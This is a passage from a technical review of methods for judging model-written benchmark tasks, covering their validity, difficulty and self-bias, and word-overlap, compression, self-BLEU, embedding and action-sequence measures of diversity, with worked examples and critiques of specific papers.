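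A small review gives only a rough estimate of how many questions are valid. For DROP, all 16 questions from the final prompt were valid, but only 89% were valid in a sample of 100. These results are consistent, since the Wilson interval for 16 out of 16 extends down to 81%. For CondaQA, 73% of the questions in the larger sample were valid.

The language researchers often preferred the generated items. For edits that reword a negation, they chose the generated version in 32% of comparisons and the human version in 19%, and called the rest ties. They chose the human version more often than the generated one in only one category, edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question. Each category had only about 30 comparisons, a small sample.

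Gill and colleagues kept only generated questions that one author had judged valid and for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. They then tested five language models on the generated and human-written versions of each benchmark. Scores on the generated versions were 17 to 24 points higher for DROP, and accuracy was 0.4 to 14 points higher for CondaQA. Reviewers who checked only validity would have had no reason to expect the higher scores.

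The DROP comparison probably exaggerates the effect of using a model as the author. DROP's original writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, but GPT-4-Turbo did not. The agreement rule may also have removed some of the harder generated questions along with the ambiguous ones. CondaQA is the fairer comparison on the first point, and its smaller gains are a more believable estimate of the effect of changing the author.

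Gill and colleagues suggest that the review process may be partly responsible. They used prompts that broke the work into steps and discarded any output that failed a filter, which made the questions more valid but may also have made them simpler. Human writers interpreted the guidelines more loosely and wrote much longer questions for CondaQA.

SafeArena offers a similar comparison for agents. All five agents completed more of the safe tasks that GPT-4o-Mini had helped to write than of those people wrote alone. The safe tasks are a cleaner test of difficulty because GPT-4o-Mini was prompted to write harmful tasks that were less explicit than the examples, which may affect how often agents refuse.

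| Agent | Hand-written safe tasks completed | Model-assisted safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 16% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 21% | 30% |

With 150 hand-written and 100 model-assisted tasks, only GPT-4o's difference of 16 points, with a margin of error of about 12, is clearly larger than chance. The other four agents' differences are in the same direction, but all five attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually easy ones could have raised every agent's score. The two groups of tasks may also differ in their mix of websites. On the harmful tasks, three agents completed more of the model-assisted ones, GPT-4o-Mini completed 14% of both groups, and Llama completed slightly fewer of the model-assisted ones.

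Tasks written by models can be hard. Butt and colleagues report that all seven leading models they tested struggled with their generated benchmarks, and did worse as the number of constraints grew. An earlier scheduling benchmark, in which most tasks involved two people and one day, was too easy for OpenAI's o1-preview. Butt and colleagues' results don't contradict those from CondaQA, because nobody wrote a matching set by hand under the same constraints, but they do show that designers can raise the difficulty deliberately. However, adding constraints to one kind of task can produce a set that is both hard and repetitive.

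Trial runs are a more direct way to find easy tasks than reading them. In *CUA-SWE*, when an agent succeeds in a trial, the model writes a similar but harder task. When an agent fails, people first confirm that the task itself was not at fault, and then the model writes an easier one. The resulting benchmark was not easy for agents in September 2026, when the best one, using GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.9% across the four kinds of software. However, the trials measure difficulty only for the agents that took part, and the order of difficulty may differ for other agents.

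### Tasks that favour the model that wrote them

A language model may also do unusually well on tasks it wrote itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each generate a maths test and a test of language understanding, with stored answers. They compared each model's results with its results on established human-written tests. Because some tests are harder than others, they divided a model's score s by the average score m of all seven models on the same test. The self-bias is the difference between the two ratios:

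s(own test) / m(own test) − s(human test) / m(human test).

The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average score on a test is 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about six points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much of this came from each part of a test. In one experiment, a model wrote the answer key for human-written questions. If it put a wrong answer in the key and gave the same answer when tested, it was marked correct. In another, the model only reworded human-written questions. To isolate the effect of the model's choice of questions, they used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of a human to reword the model's own questions and answer them again.

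| Source of self-bias | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they overlap, but wrong answers clearly matter most. This is fairly good news for agent benchmarks, where people verify the stored answers or run the checks. If the other two parts are additive, together they are still worth about three points in maths and one in language understanding at an average score of 60%. Reviewers who only read the questions would leave the wrong answers in place.

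The human-written tests were also a biased baseline. Some models did relatively badly on generated tests in general, and Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, meaning that these models had already seen the human-written questions in training. This inflated their scores on the human-written tests and made their results on new questions look poor by comparison.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give more weight to style in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study of machine translation in which a model can both write the source texts and score the translations. Each role biased the results towards the model itself, and every model that did both ranked itself first. The bias remained when the prompts asked for varied texts, because each model still wrote in its own uniform style. Making the source texts more varied reduced the bias but did not remove it. A model's uniform style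 may therefore cause both the similarity among test items and the advantage for the model that wrote them, and reviewing the whole set could help with both.

Models related to the one that wrote the items might also have an advantage on them. On CondaQA, Gill and colleagues counted how often a model answered a question correctly for a passage and all three of its edited versions. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the items instead of people, the three OpenAI models improved by 6 to 10 points, while Meta's Llama 3.3 fell by 15, from first place to last, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell by 1. But judging from the percentages, there were only 43 human-written and 44 generated groups of passages, too few to rule out chance. On DROP, Llama's score rose more than any other model's, which is evidence against a general advantage for OpenAI's models.

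There is even less evidence for agents. In SafeArena, GPT-4o-Mini was used to help write some of the tasks and was also one of the five agents tested. Its success rate on safe tasks was 1.4 times as high on the model-assisted tasks as on the hand-written ones, but the average for the other four agents rose by the same factor, so it shows no special advantage on tasks it helped to write. GPT-4o, from the same company, had the largest gain, but one related model is not enough to establish a pattern.

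Mazumder and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to draft their tasks and, as a precaution, excluded it from the evaluation. They did evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an earlier model from the same family, which may have benefited if related models share a style. The 39 hand-written tasks are too few to show whether it did.

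## Measuring shared wording

With a score for how similar two instructions are, a program can compare every pair of tasks in a benchmark within minutes. The simplest scores count shared words. They take little compute and are easy to check by hand, but they measure only overlap in wording. Some apply to a pair of instructions and others to a whole set.

### Scoring a pair

ROUGE-L, the score behind Self-Instruct's filter, allows other words to come between the shared ones. If two texts have m and n words and their longest shared series has L words, the usual form of the score is

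ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (m + n).

Jaccard similarity ignores order and repetition. If X and Y are the sets of different words in the two texts, it is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more diversity. Suppose that a benchmark already contains instruction A, and a language model proposes B, C and D:

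- A: "Open the email and save the invoice to the Desktop"
- B: "Open the email and save the receipt to the Desktop"
- C: "Put the attached bill in my Desktop folder"
- D: "Open the email and delete the invoice from the Desktop"

A and D have ten words each. Ignoring case, they share eight in the same order (all but "save" and "to" in A), so their ROUGE-L F1 is 16/20, or 0.80. Each instruction has eight distinct words, because "the" appears three times. Six of those words are in both instructions and ten are in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.60.

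| Candidate | ROUGE-L F1 with A | Jaccard with A | What it requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.90 | 0.78 | The same steps with another document |
| C | 0.22 | 0.14 | Possibly the same job as A |
| D | 0.80 | 0.60 | A different job, deleting a file |

Self-Instruct's cut-off of 0.7 would reject B and D and keep C. But D needs a different action and a different check from A, while C could be the same job as A if the attached bill is the invoice. No cut-off would keep D and reject C, because D scores higher than C.

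Leaving out common words doesn't help either. *PBBQ* (2025), a Persian benchmark of social bias, did this before measuring its vocabulary. Without "the", "and", "to" and "from", B and D both have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67 with A, so the score no longer separates a changed document from a changed action. Jaccard can also miss a reversal. "Move the file from Desktop to Documents" and "Move the file from Documents to Desktop" score 1, although one undoes the other. Their ROUGE-L F1 is 0.71.

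Both scores fall when one text is much longer than the other. A candidate could repeat A in full and add "before you do anything else on this computer today". Those nine extra words would lower ROUGE-L F1 to 0.69, just low enough to pass the filter, and Jaccard to 0.47. But two long instructions are likely to share more everyday words by chance. Contamination checks that search for a shared run of 13 words would miss even an exact copy of A, because A has only ten words.

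The similarity score of two instructions depends only on those two, but the effect of a cut-off also depends on the rest of the set. As Self-Instruct's pool grows, a new instruction is more likely to be too similar to one already there.

### Scoring a whole set

Researchers who built early chatbots needed a score for many texts at once, because their systems gave replies like "I don't know" to almost everything. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-n for this purpose. An n-gram is a run of n words, and

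distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams.

A higher score means more diversity. Instructions A to D contain 38 words, 17 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.45. They contain 34 two-word runs, 22 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.65.

Distinct-1 falls as a set of tasks grows, even if every new task is a different job. Suppose a benchmark's instructions are 15 words each and use a vocabulary of 1,000 words. With 100 instructions, distinct-1 can't exceed 0.67, and with 1,000 instructions it can't exceed 0.07. Longer instructions lower the score in the same way.

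Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, confirmed the effect of length on samples of 2,000 sentences. The score dropped sharply for longer sentences, even when a program drew every word from the same fixed distribution. Their correction divides the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect if all C words in the set came at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

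adjusted distinct-1 = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

With V = 1,000, a random draw of 1,500 words contains about 777 different words, and a draw of 15,000 contains nearly all 1,000. Plain distinct-1 would fall from 0.52 in the smaller draw to 0.07 in the larger one, while the adjusted score would stay at about 1.

Liu and colleagues also compared both scores with crowd workers' ratings of ten chatbot methods. The correction raised the correlation with these ratings from 0.67 to 0.70 on one dataset and from 0.56 to 0.60 on another. With only ten methods, such small gains could be due to chance, so the arithmetic supports the correction better than these results do. The correction is imperfect, since the adjusted score still fell with length on Twitter data.

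Compression is another way to score a set. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one and compute

compression ratio = original size / compressed size.

A higher ratio means less diversity. Their prose describes the fraction the other way up, but their formula and results use this version.

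The ratio tends to rise with the amount of text, because later passages have more earlier text to match. In the same study, news articles averaging 452 words had a ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37. The ratio also depends on the order of the texts, because gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 640 instructions as long as A. Variants stored side by side can therefore compress better than the same variants scattered through a large file.

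Text length and dataset size can change which dataset looks most varied. Among five collections of instructions for training chat models, the human-written Dolly had the lowest ratio, 2.58, and Open Assistant had 2.89. When Shaib, Barrow and colleagues cut all five to the same number of instructions and the same length, Open Assistant had the lowest ratio, 2.37, and Dolly was third with 2.83. Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions, which were written by language models, were the most repetitive before and after the cut.

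### Two versions of self-BLEU

Self-BLEU adapts a score for machine translation. BLEU compares a text with one or more reference texts. For each n from 1 to M, usually 4, it takes p_n, the share of the text's n-grams that also appear in a reference. It combines these shares as

BLEU = BP × exp((log p_1 + … + log p_M) / M),

where BP is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. An n-gram that the text repeats counts no more often than it appears in any one reference.

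Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed using the rest of the set as the references. Each text s_i gets one BLEU score against all the others together, and self-BLEU is the average over the N texts in the set S:

all-others self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(s_i, all of S except s_i).

Other papers score each text against one other text at a time and average over all the pairs. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives this formula:

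pairwise self-BLEU = (1/(N(N − 1))) × Σ BLEU(s_i, s_j), over all pairs with i ≠ j.

In both versions of self-BLEU, a lower score means the instructions are more diverse, but the two scores for the same set can differ widely. For example, with single words and two-word runs (M = 2), instructions A to D have an all-others self-BLEU of 0.61 and a pairwise self-BLEU of 0.34.

Instruction A accounts for part of this gap. It shares "save the" with B and "the invoice" with D. When B, C and D are used together as references, only "invoice to" has no match, and A scores 0.94. When each is used alone, A scores 0.84 against B, 0 against C and 0.67 against D, for an average of 0.50.

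The all-others version also rises with the size of the set, since each added text is another chance to find a match, while the pairwise version has no such built-in trend. So an all-others figure means little without the number of texts, which papers don't always give. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the number used in Texygen is unclear, and scores each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999.

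Even papers that use the same version may not be comparable. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation and "very significant differences" between those in use. It also reports that Texygen's original code includes each text among its own references, possibly by mistake. A text matches itself perfectly, so this would make every score 1. Zhu and colleagues published scores from 0.41 to 0.97 for Texygen's models, so those runs can't have included every text among its own references.

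The handling of zero counts also affects the score, especially for short instructions. C shares no two-word run with A, B or D, so its BLEU score is 0 regardless of how many single words it shares with them. *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2018) replaced zero counts with 0.1, which would give C about 0.05 in the all-others version. The paper also avoided the usual M = 4 because four-word matches were too rare in its chatbot replies to give stable scores.

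Some papers reverse the scale, such as *ReviewAgents* (2025), which reports an "inverse" self-BLEU where higher means more diverse. Others multiply the score by 100. A benchmark's self-BLEU is therefore informative only when reported with the version, the value of M, the treatment of zeros and the number of texts.

Designers use the measure as evidence of variety. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) applied the all-others version to test questions that GPT-4o had written, and took the results as confirmation that the questions were diverse. But a low average from any version of the measure is weak evidence of diversity.

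### Why an average hides clusters

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks made from 100 templates, with five variants each. Two variants of the same template have a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.95, and two tasks from different templates have 0.15. Each task shares a template with four of the 499 others, so only 0.8% of all pairs have the higher score. The average over all pairs is 0.156, compared with 0.150 if no two tasks shared a template.

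The number that reveals the problem is each task's similarity to its nearest neighbour, the most similar other task in the set:

nearest(i) = the largest value of sim(s_i, s_j) over all j ≠ i.

In this benchmark it is 0.95 for every task. In the set of A to D, the six pairs average 0.51, though no pair scores close to that. The nearest-neighbour scores are 0.90 for A and B, 0.80 for D and 0.22 for C.

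All-others self-BLEU is less prone to this problem than a pairwise average, because one very similar text among the references is enough to raise a text's score. But the score can also be high when a text shares a few words with each of many unrelated texts, and it doesn't identify which tasks are alike. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions research in which self-BLEU was poor at detecting mode collapse, where a model produces only a small family of similar texts.

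A benchmark paper could report the median nearest-neighbour score, the share of tasks above a cut-off, and the closest pairs in full so that readers can judge them. It should also report how many neighbours each task has above the cut-off, because a task with one near-duplicate and a task with fifty can have the same nearest-neighbour score, but the group of fifty-one affects the success rate much more than the pair does.

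Nearest-neighbour scores tend to rise as a set grows, because each task has more possible neighbours, so comparing two benchmarks fairly requires samples of equal size. They also have the same faults as the underlying score. For example, C looks like the most original of the four instructions, although it may be the only one that asks for the same task as A.

Computing pairwise scores such as self-BLEU means comparing every pair of texts, which is easy for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks. A training set of 50,000 instructions has 1.25 billion pairs. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues estimated that these scores would take between 48 and 800 hours to compute at about that size, and left the scores out of their comparison of instruction collections.

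### Repeated grammar

Instructions can follow one sentence pattern without sharing many words. "Save the invoice to the Desktop" and "Add the kettle to the basket" both consist of a verb, "the", a noun, "to", "the" and another noun, but their ROUGE-L F1 is only 0.50. A generator could fill this pattern with new verbs and nouns a thousand times, and every instruction would stay below a cut-off of 0.7.

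In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns by replacing every word with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. They then searched for sequences of four to eight parts of speech that recur across many texts. In one of their examples, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of parts of speech but share only the word "a".

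Three measures of repetition are the share of texts with at least one common pattern, the number of patterns per word, and the compression ratio of the parts of speech. On all three, a higher value means less diversity. The share of texts depends heavily on length, since a longer text has more chances to contain a pattern. Counting patterns per word corrects for this.

When OLMo-7B, a small open model, summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained a common pattern six words long. A pattern could count as common with as few as four appearances in the dataset, so a comparison with human-written summaries is more informative than the 97% figure alone. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues found that models generally used such patterns at a higher rate than people did.

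Adding randomness, which lets a model depart more freely from its most likely next word, made little difference. The share for film reviews stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across the settings tested. However, the experiment covered a fairly narrow range of settings and used only one model.

The patterns probably come from the models' pre-training data. In a sample of that data, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues found 76% of the patterns that appear in model-written text, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. Later training, including training on human preferences, did not remove them. A designer who wants varied sentences may therefore need to request specific sentence forms or rewrite the instructions.

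A shared grammatical pattern doesn't by itself make two tasks redundant. The invoice and kettle instructions, for example, lead to different steps on different sites. The pattern matters if an agent has learned to handle that sentence form and struggles with others.

### Which measures are redundant

Most of these scores count repeated words in some way, so reporting six of them may give little more information than reporting two. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues tested this on news summaries. They had six language models summarise 500 articles from each of two datasets, computed each score for every model and for human-written texts, and checked which scores rose and fell together.

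The compression ratio was moderately to highly correlated with the other n-gram scores, including a variant of distinct-n that sums the ratios for n from 1 to 4. It is also much faster to compute than pairwise scores. The paper recommends reporting four measures: the compression ratios of the words and of the parts of speech, self-BLEU, and self-repetition, which counts how often a text's four-word sequences appear in other texts. It also describes text length as essential to report alongside any of these.

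The compression ratio of the parts of speech best distinguished human writing from model writing. On one dataset, it was 5.33 for human-written summaries and between 5.46 and 5.94 for the models' summaries. The gap remained when all summaries were cut to the same length (5.18 against 5.38 to 5.63), so it was not due only to the human summaries being the shortest.

The case for self-BLEU is weaker. They recommend it because it correlated only weakly with the compression ratio, which suggests that it measures something different. But on that dataset, seven of the nine sources of text had a self-BLEU of 0.003 or less, and the other two had 0.036 and 0.047. A score that is almost always near zero can't correlate strongly with much, so the weak correlation may only reflect these low scores. They also describe self-BLEU as a comparison of pairs, so the result may not apply to the version that compares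 each text with all the others.

This study did not test whether the same measures are redundant for agent instructions, which are usually shorter than news summaries and more alike in form. For a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, speed is not a good reason to choose the compression ratio over comparing every pair. Designers could report both, since the ratio shows how repetitive the set is overall and nearest neighbours show where the repetition is.

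### An audit of robot instructions

In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (January 2026), Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues applied many of these measures to instructions for training and testing robots. They studied five datasets for models that turn camera images and a command into movements. For comparison, they included ALFRED and SCOUT, two robotics datasets with a stronger focus on language, and collections for training chat models, such as OASST2 and Alpaca. They split all instructions into sentences and removed punctuation before counting.

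| Dataset | Sentences | Unique sentences | Different words | Compression ratio | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 | 118.20 | 0.19 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 | 64.90 | 0.15 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 | 158.86 | 0.30 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 | 56.64 | 0.29 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 | 134.86 | 0.38 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 | 5.91 | 0.21 |
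| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 | 4.85 | 0.07 |
| OASST2 | 42,000 | 39,301 | 35,445 | 2.75 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca | 53,000 | 52,996 | 18,141 | 3.20 | 0.10 |

In each of the five datasets at the top, fewer than 2% of the sentences are unique, mainly because the datasets contain many recordings of a robot carrying out the same command. The number of recordings is therefore a poor guide to the number of different commands. Repeating commands is a sensible way to collect movements, so the huge compression ratios don't mean that the designers tried and failed to write varied instructions.

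A dataset can have a low average ROUGE-L even when many of its sentences are repeated, as RT-1 shows. Its average of 0.19 is slightly lower than ALFRED's 0.21, so by this measure it is at least as diverse. But RT-1 has only 577 unique sentences, compared with ALFRED's 126,005. Wanna and colleagues calculated the average from random samples of 1,000 sentences. In any such sample of RT-1, at least 423 sentences must repeat others word for word, so their nearest-neighbour scores would all be 1. The average stays low because two sentences drawn at random are usually about different objects or actions.

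The number of different words is easier to interpret. RT-1's vocabulary fits in a short paragraph and consists mostly of words for groceries, kitchen furniture and colours, plus a few verbs such as "pick", "move" and "knock". BRIDGE has fewer than a tenth as many unique sentences as Language Table but uses more different words, 1,189 compared with 928. More sentences therefore don't guarantee a richer vocabulary, particularly when they describe the same few coloured blocks.

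The grammar was repetitive too. The most common sequence of parts of speech accounted for 11% of unique sentences in RT-1 and 24% in TacoPlay. Commands with several steps were common across the datasets, but fewer than 2% of commands contained a negation or a condition, such as "if you have picked up the apple, wash it". A robot could therefore do well on these datasets without learning to handle "not" or "if".

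Wanna and colleagues also counted which verbs appear with which objects. In RT-1, commands often tell the robot to pick up the banana but never to move it. A robot trained on these commands could learn to ignore the verb and pick up any banana it sees. The study describes the datasets and doesn't test whether robots do this. None of the scores in the table would reveal the risk, because they measure how often words recur, not whether one word predicts another.

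## Measuring shared meaning and shared action sequences

Word counts miss tasks with the same meaning but different wording, which may include instructions A and C. Embeddings can detect some of these. Structural measures compare the actions each task requires, regardless of wording.

### Cosine similarity

An embedding's list of numbers, usually several hundred long, can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed starting point. The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

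cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| × |v|),

where d is the number of values in each list and |u| is the length of the arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A higher cosine means that the texts are more alike.

Embedding models crowd their outputs into a narrow range of directions, so unrelated texts often have a clearly positive cosine, rather than the value near 0 they would have if embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. How high the cosine is depends on the model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six common models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. All six models ranked the pairs in much the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their scores were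 on very different scales.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. A filter with that cut-off would be fairly strict about what counts as a duplicate if it used all-mpnet, but with gte-base it would treat most of the pairs as duplicates. The right cut-off also depends on the model when comparing computer code. According to *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a score of 0.71 is already a strong match with one small model, while with another a strong match requires about 0.92.

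This makes cut-offs from different papers hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues counted chatbot answers with a similarity above 0.8, and Mazumder and colleagues flagged pairs of tasks with a similarity above 0.90. The second cut-off is only certain to be stricter if both teams used the same embedding model.

Tacheny corrected the scales by fitting a rising curve for each model that converts its cosines into human ratings. On new pairs from the same collection, a converted score of 0.8 then meant nearly the same thing for every model, and people agreed with 79% to 86% of the matches. The curves worked less well on two other collections of rated sentences, where the converted scores were too low and, for three of the six models, further from the human ratings than the raw cosines.

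The new collections differed in both their sentences and their instructions for raters, so the experiment can't show which caused the shift. Tacheny suggests that the raters may have been judging different things, because two sentences can be closely related without having the same meaning. This distinction matters for agent tasks, since saving an invoice and deleting it are closely related requests but different tasks. To choose a cut-off for a benchmark, designers would need people to label a sample of its own pairs as the same task or different tasks, then compare those labels with scores from the embedding model they plan to use.

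They would also need to know how similar unrelated tasks appear. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot remembers an early remark when a later one makes it relevant, and reports both the word overlap and the embedding similarity between the two remarks. In three of its five categories, over 94% of the pairs had no content words in common. In the deadline category, the two remarks had an average cosine of 0.464 with a version of bge-base. The early remark had almost the same cosine, 0.473, with the other turns of the conversation, which were deliberately unrelated to it. Those other turns kept to one topic and averaged around 0.65 with each other.

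With this model, a cosine of 0.46 is weak evidence of any connection between two texts, and 0.65 may only mean that they share a topic. Readers could judge how unusual the closest pairs are if they knew the average cosine of randomly chosen pairs of tasks. This baseline would probably be higher for a benchmark whose tasks all take place in an online shop than for one that covers many applications.

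### The diversity score of OS-Blind

Grouping tasks that are nearly the same can reduce a set of pairwise similarities to a single score. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out can cause harm. They use the score to help argue that earlier safety benchmarks relied too much on templates.

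Their score takes account of both the instruction and what is on the screen when the task begins:

1. CLIP, a model that produces embeddings for both text and images, converts each instruction and each first screenshot into an embedding.
2. For every pair of tasks, a program computes one cosine for the instructions and another for the screenshots. It rescales each to run from 0 to 1 using s = (1 + cosine)/2.
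3. The program links two tasks if either rescaled similarity is at least 0.99, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.98.
4. It counts the connected groups, C. Two tasks belong to the same group if a chain of links joins them, and a task with no links is a group of its own.
5. It divides by the number of tasks, N, so the score is C/N. A higher score means more diversity.

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, a to e, and the only links are between a and b and between b and c. The groups are {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

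Tasks a and c are in the same group, but they need not be similar. If both links come from the instructions, the cosine between the instructions of a and c could be as low as 0.92, well below the cut-off. If a and b have nearly the same instruction while b and c have nearly the same screenshot, a and c may have nothing in common. A chain of eight links between instructions is enough, in principle, to join two instructions whose cosine is zero.

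OS-Blind scored 0.74, compared with 0.22 for OS-Harm and 0.02 for the computer-use part of VPI-Bench, two earlier safety benchmarks. On this measure, OS-Blind's 300 tasks form about 222 groups, while the VPI-Bench tasks form roughly one group for every 50 tasks.

Such a large gap probably reflects a real difference in how the tasks look to an agent at the start. It is weaker evidence that the instructions differ, because one shared screen is enough to link two tasks. A benchmark with 100 unrelated instructions would score 0.01 if every task began on the same empty desktop. Ding and colleagues consider the rule conservative because it counts such tasks as one, but editing a photo and writing a letter test different skills even if both start from an empty desktop. The paper reports only the combined score, not the separate scores for instructions and screenshots that would show how much each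 contributed to the low results.

The VPI-Bench score may also differ from what the original benchmark would have scored, because Ding and colleagues measured it after rewriting the configuration files and rebuilding the tasks in the desktop environment that OS-Blind uses. If this made any screens more alike, it would have lowered the score. The original could therefore have scored higher, though it would need many more groups to approach 0.74.

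The cut-off of 0.99 has the opposite effect and makes every benchmark look more varied. The rescaling makes this cut-off look somewhat less strict than it is, because it raises low similarities. For example, a cosine of 0.46, typical of unrelated remarks in TriggerBench, becomes 0.73. Two instructions that request the same outcome in different words would rarely reach 0.99, so the score counts them as separate unless their first screens match. The score is therefore best at finding near-copies and shared screens, and it will miss many paraphrases.

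Ding and colleagues report only one cut-off, and others could give very different numbers of groups. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compared cut-offs on a collection of agent programs, using a distance based on code structure. It found 112 distinct groups when only programs within a distance of 0.001 counted as duplicates, 30 at 0.01 and 9 at 0.05. The cut-off can also strongly affect the number of task groups if many tasks lie close together. Plotting the score at several cut-offs would show whether OS-Blind's lead over the other two benchmarks depends on the choice of 0.99.

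The score also doesn't reflect group sizes. OS-Blind's 222 groups could be 78 pairs and 144 single tasks, or one group of 79 tasks and 221 single tasks. If the tasks in a group always succeeded or failed together, the 300 tasks would give about as much precision as 197 independent tasks in the first case, but only 14 in the second.

### Hand-written tasks can follow a pattern

Two experts designed all of OS-Blind's tasks by hand, without templates. Two annotators then examined each task independently, initially agreed on 93.67%, and settled the rest together. Building the benchmark took two months and more than 1,000 person-hours, or over three hours per task. By comparison, Xie and colleagues' generated tasks cost about ten cents each.

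Even so, some of the instructions follow one pattern. The largest category, with 64 tasks, is about fake websites that collect personal details, and the paper prints five of its instructions as examples. Four of the five have nearly the same structure. The user mentions a message from some organisation, names a text file on the desktop that contains the necessary details, and asks the agent to open the email, follow a link and fill in a form. The four messages are about a tax refund, a subscription, an investment and an insurance claim.

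These five examples show that human authorship doesn't guarantee varied wording, but not how common the pattern is among the other 59 tasks in the category or in the rest of the benchmark. People who write dozens of tasks for one category may find a sentence that works and reuse it, much as a language model does. These four instructions probably still count as distinct under the diversity score, because their different subjects and file names should be enough to bring their similarity below 0.99.

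### Maps of instructions

Some papers plot the instructions instead of computing a score. In *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) embedded the instructions from MobileRisk, their collection of 204 recorded phone tasks, and plotted them with t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions. They conclude from the plots that the instructions cover "a wide range of semantic clusters", but they report no numerical measure of this range.

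t-SNE tries to keep each dot near its closest neighbours. It does not preserve the distances between separate clusters, and the axes have no units. The method spreads out whatever texts it receives, so a hundred paraphrases of one request could fill the plot as completely as a hundred different tasks. The layout also depends on a random starting point. Sun and colleagues drew several plots with different random seeds, which guards against choosing one attractive layout, but it doesn't provide a comparison with a set known to be repetitive.

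A plot can also hide repeated instructions, because identical instructions have identical embeddings and their dots may overlap so closely that they look like one. This could matter for MobileRisk, where 51 of the 102 safe recordings are corrected versions of unsafe ones. Including corrected versions is a sensible way to test whether a safety monitor raises false alarms, but each one probably has the same or nearly the same instruction as its original. The set would then have only about 153 clearly different instructions, and a reader could not tell this from the plot.

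Sun and colleagues also adapted many of their instructions from three earlier collections, which an agent may have seen in training. A map of MobileRisk alone can't show how close the adapted instructions are to the originals. Plotting all four collections together would be more useful, especially with a table of each MobileRisk instruction's nearest neighbour in the earlier collections. Maps are useful for finding clusters to inspect, but they are weak evidence that a benchmark is diverse.

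### Comparing action sequences

Embeddings of instructions can miss tasks that require the same procedure. Consider three office tasks for an agent that can search for files, read them, edit them, send emails and print:

- Invoice task: "Correct the VAT number on the Hofmann invoice and let the client know"
- Rota task: "Theo is off sick, so take him out of Saturday's rota and warn the team leader"
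- Printing task: "Correct the VAT number on the Hofmann invoice and print it"

The invoice and rota tasks differ in wording and subject, but both require the same sequence of actions: search, read, edit, send. The printing task repeats most of the invoice task's words but ends with a different action.

A common way to compare two such sequences is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *CostBench* (2025), which compares agents' routes with the ideal one, divides this by the length of the longer sequence:

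normalised edit distance = number of edits / max(m, n),

where m and n are the lengths of the two sequences. The result is 0 for identical sequences and 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

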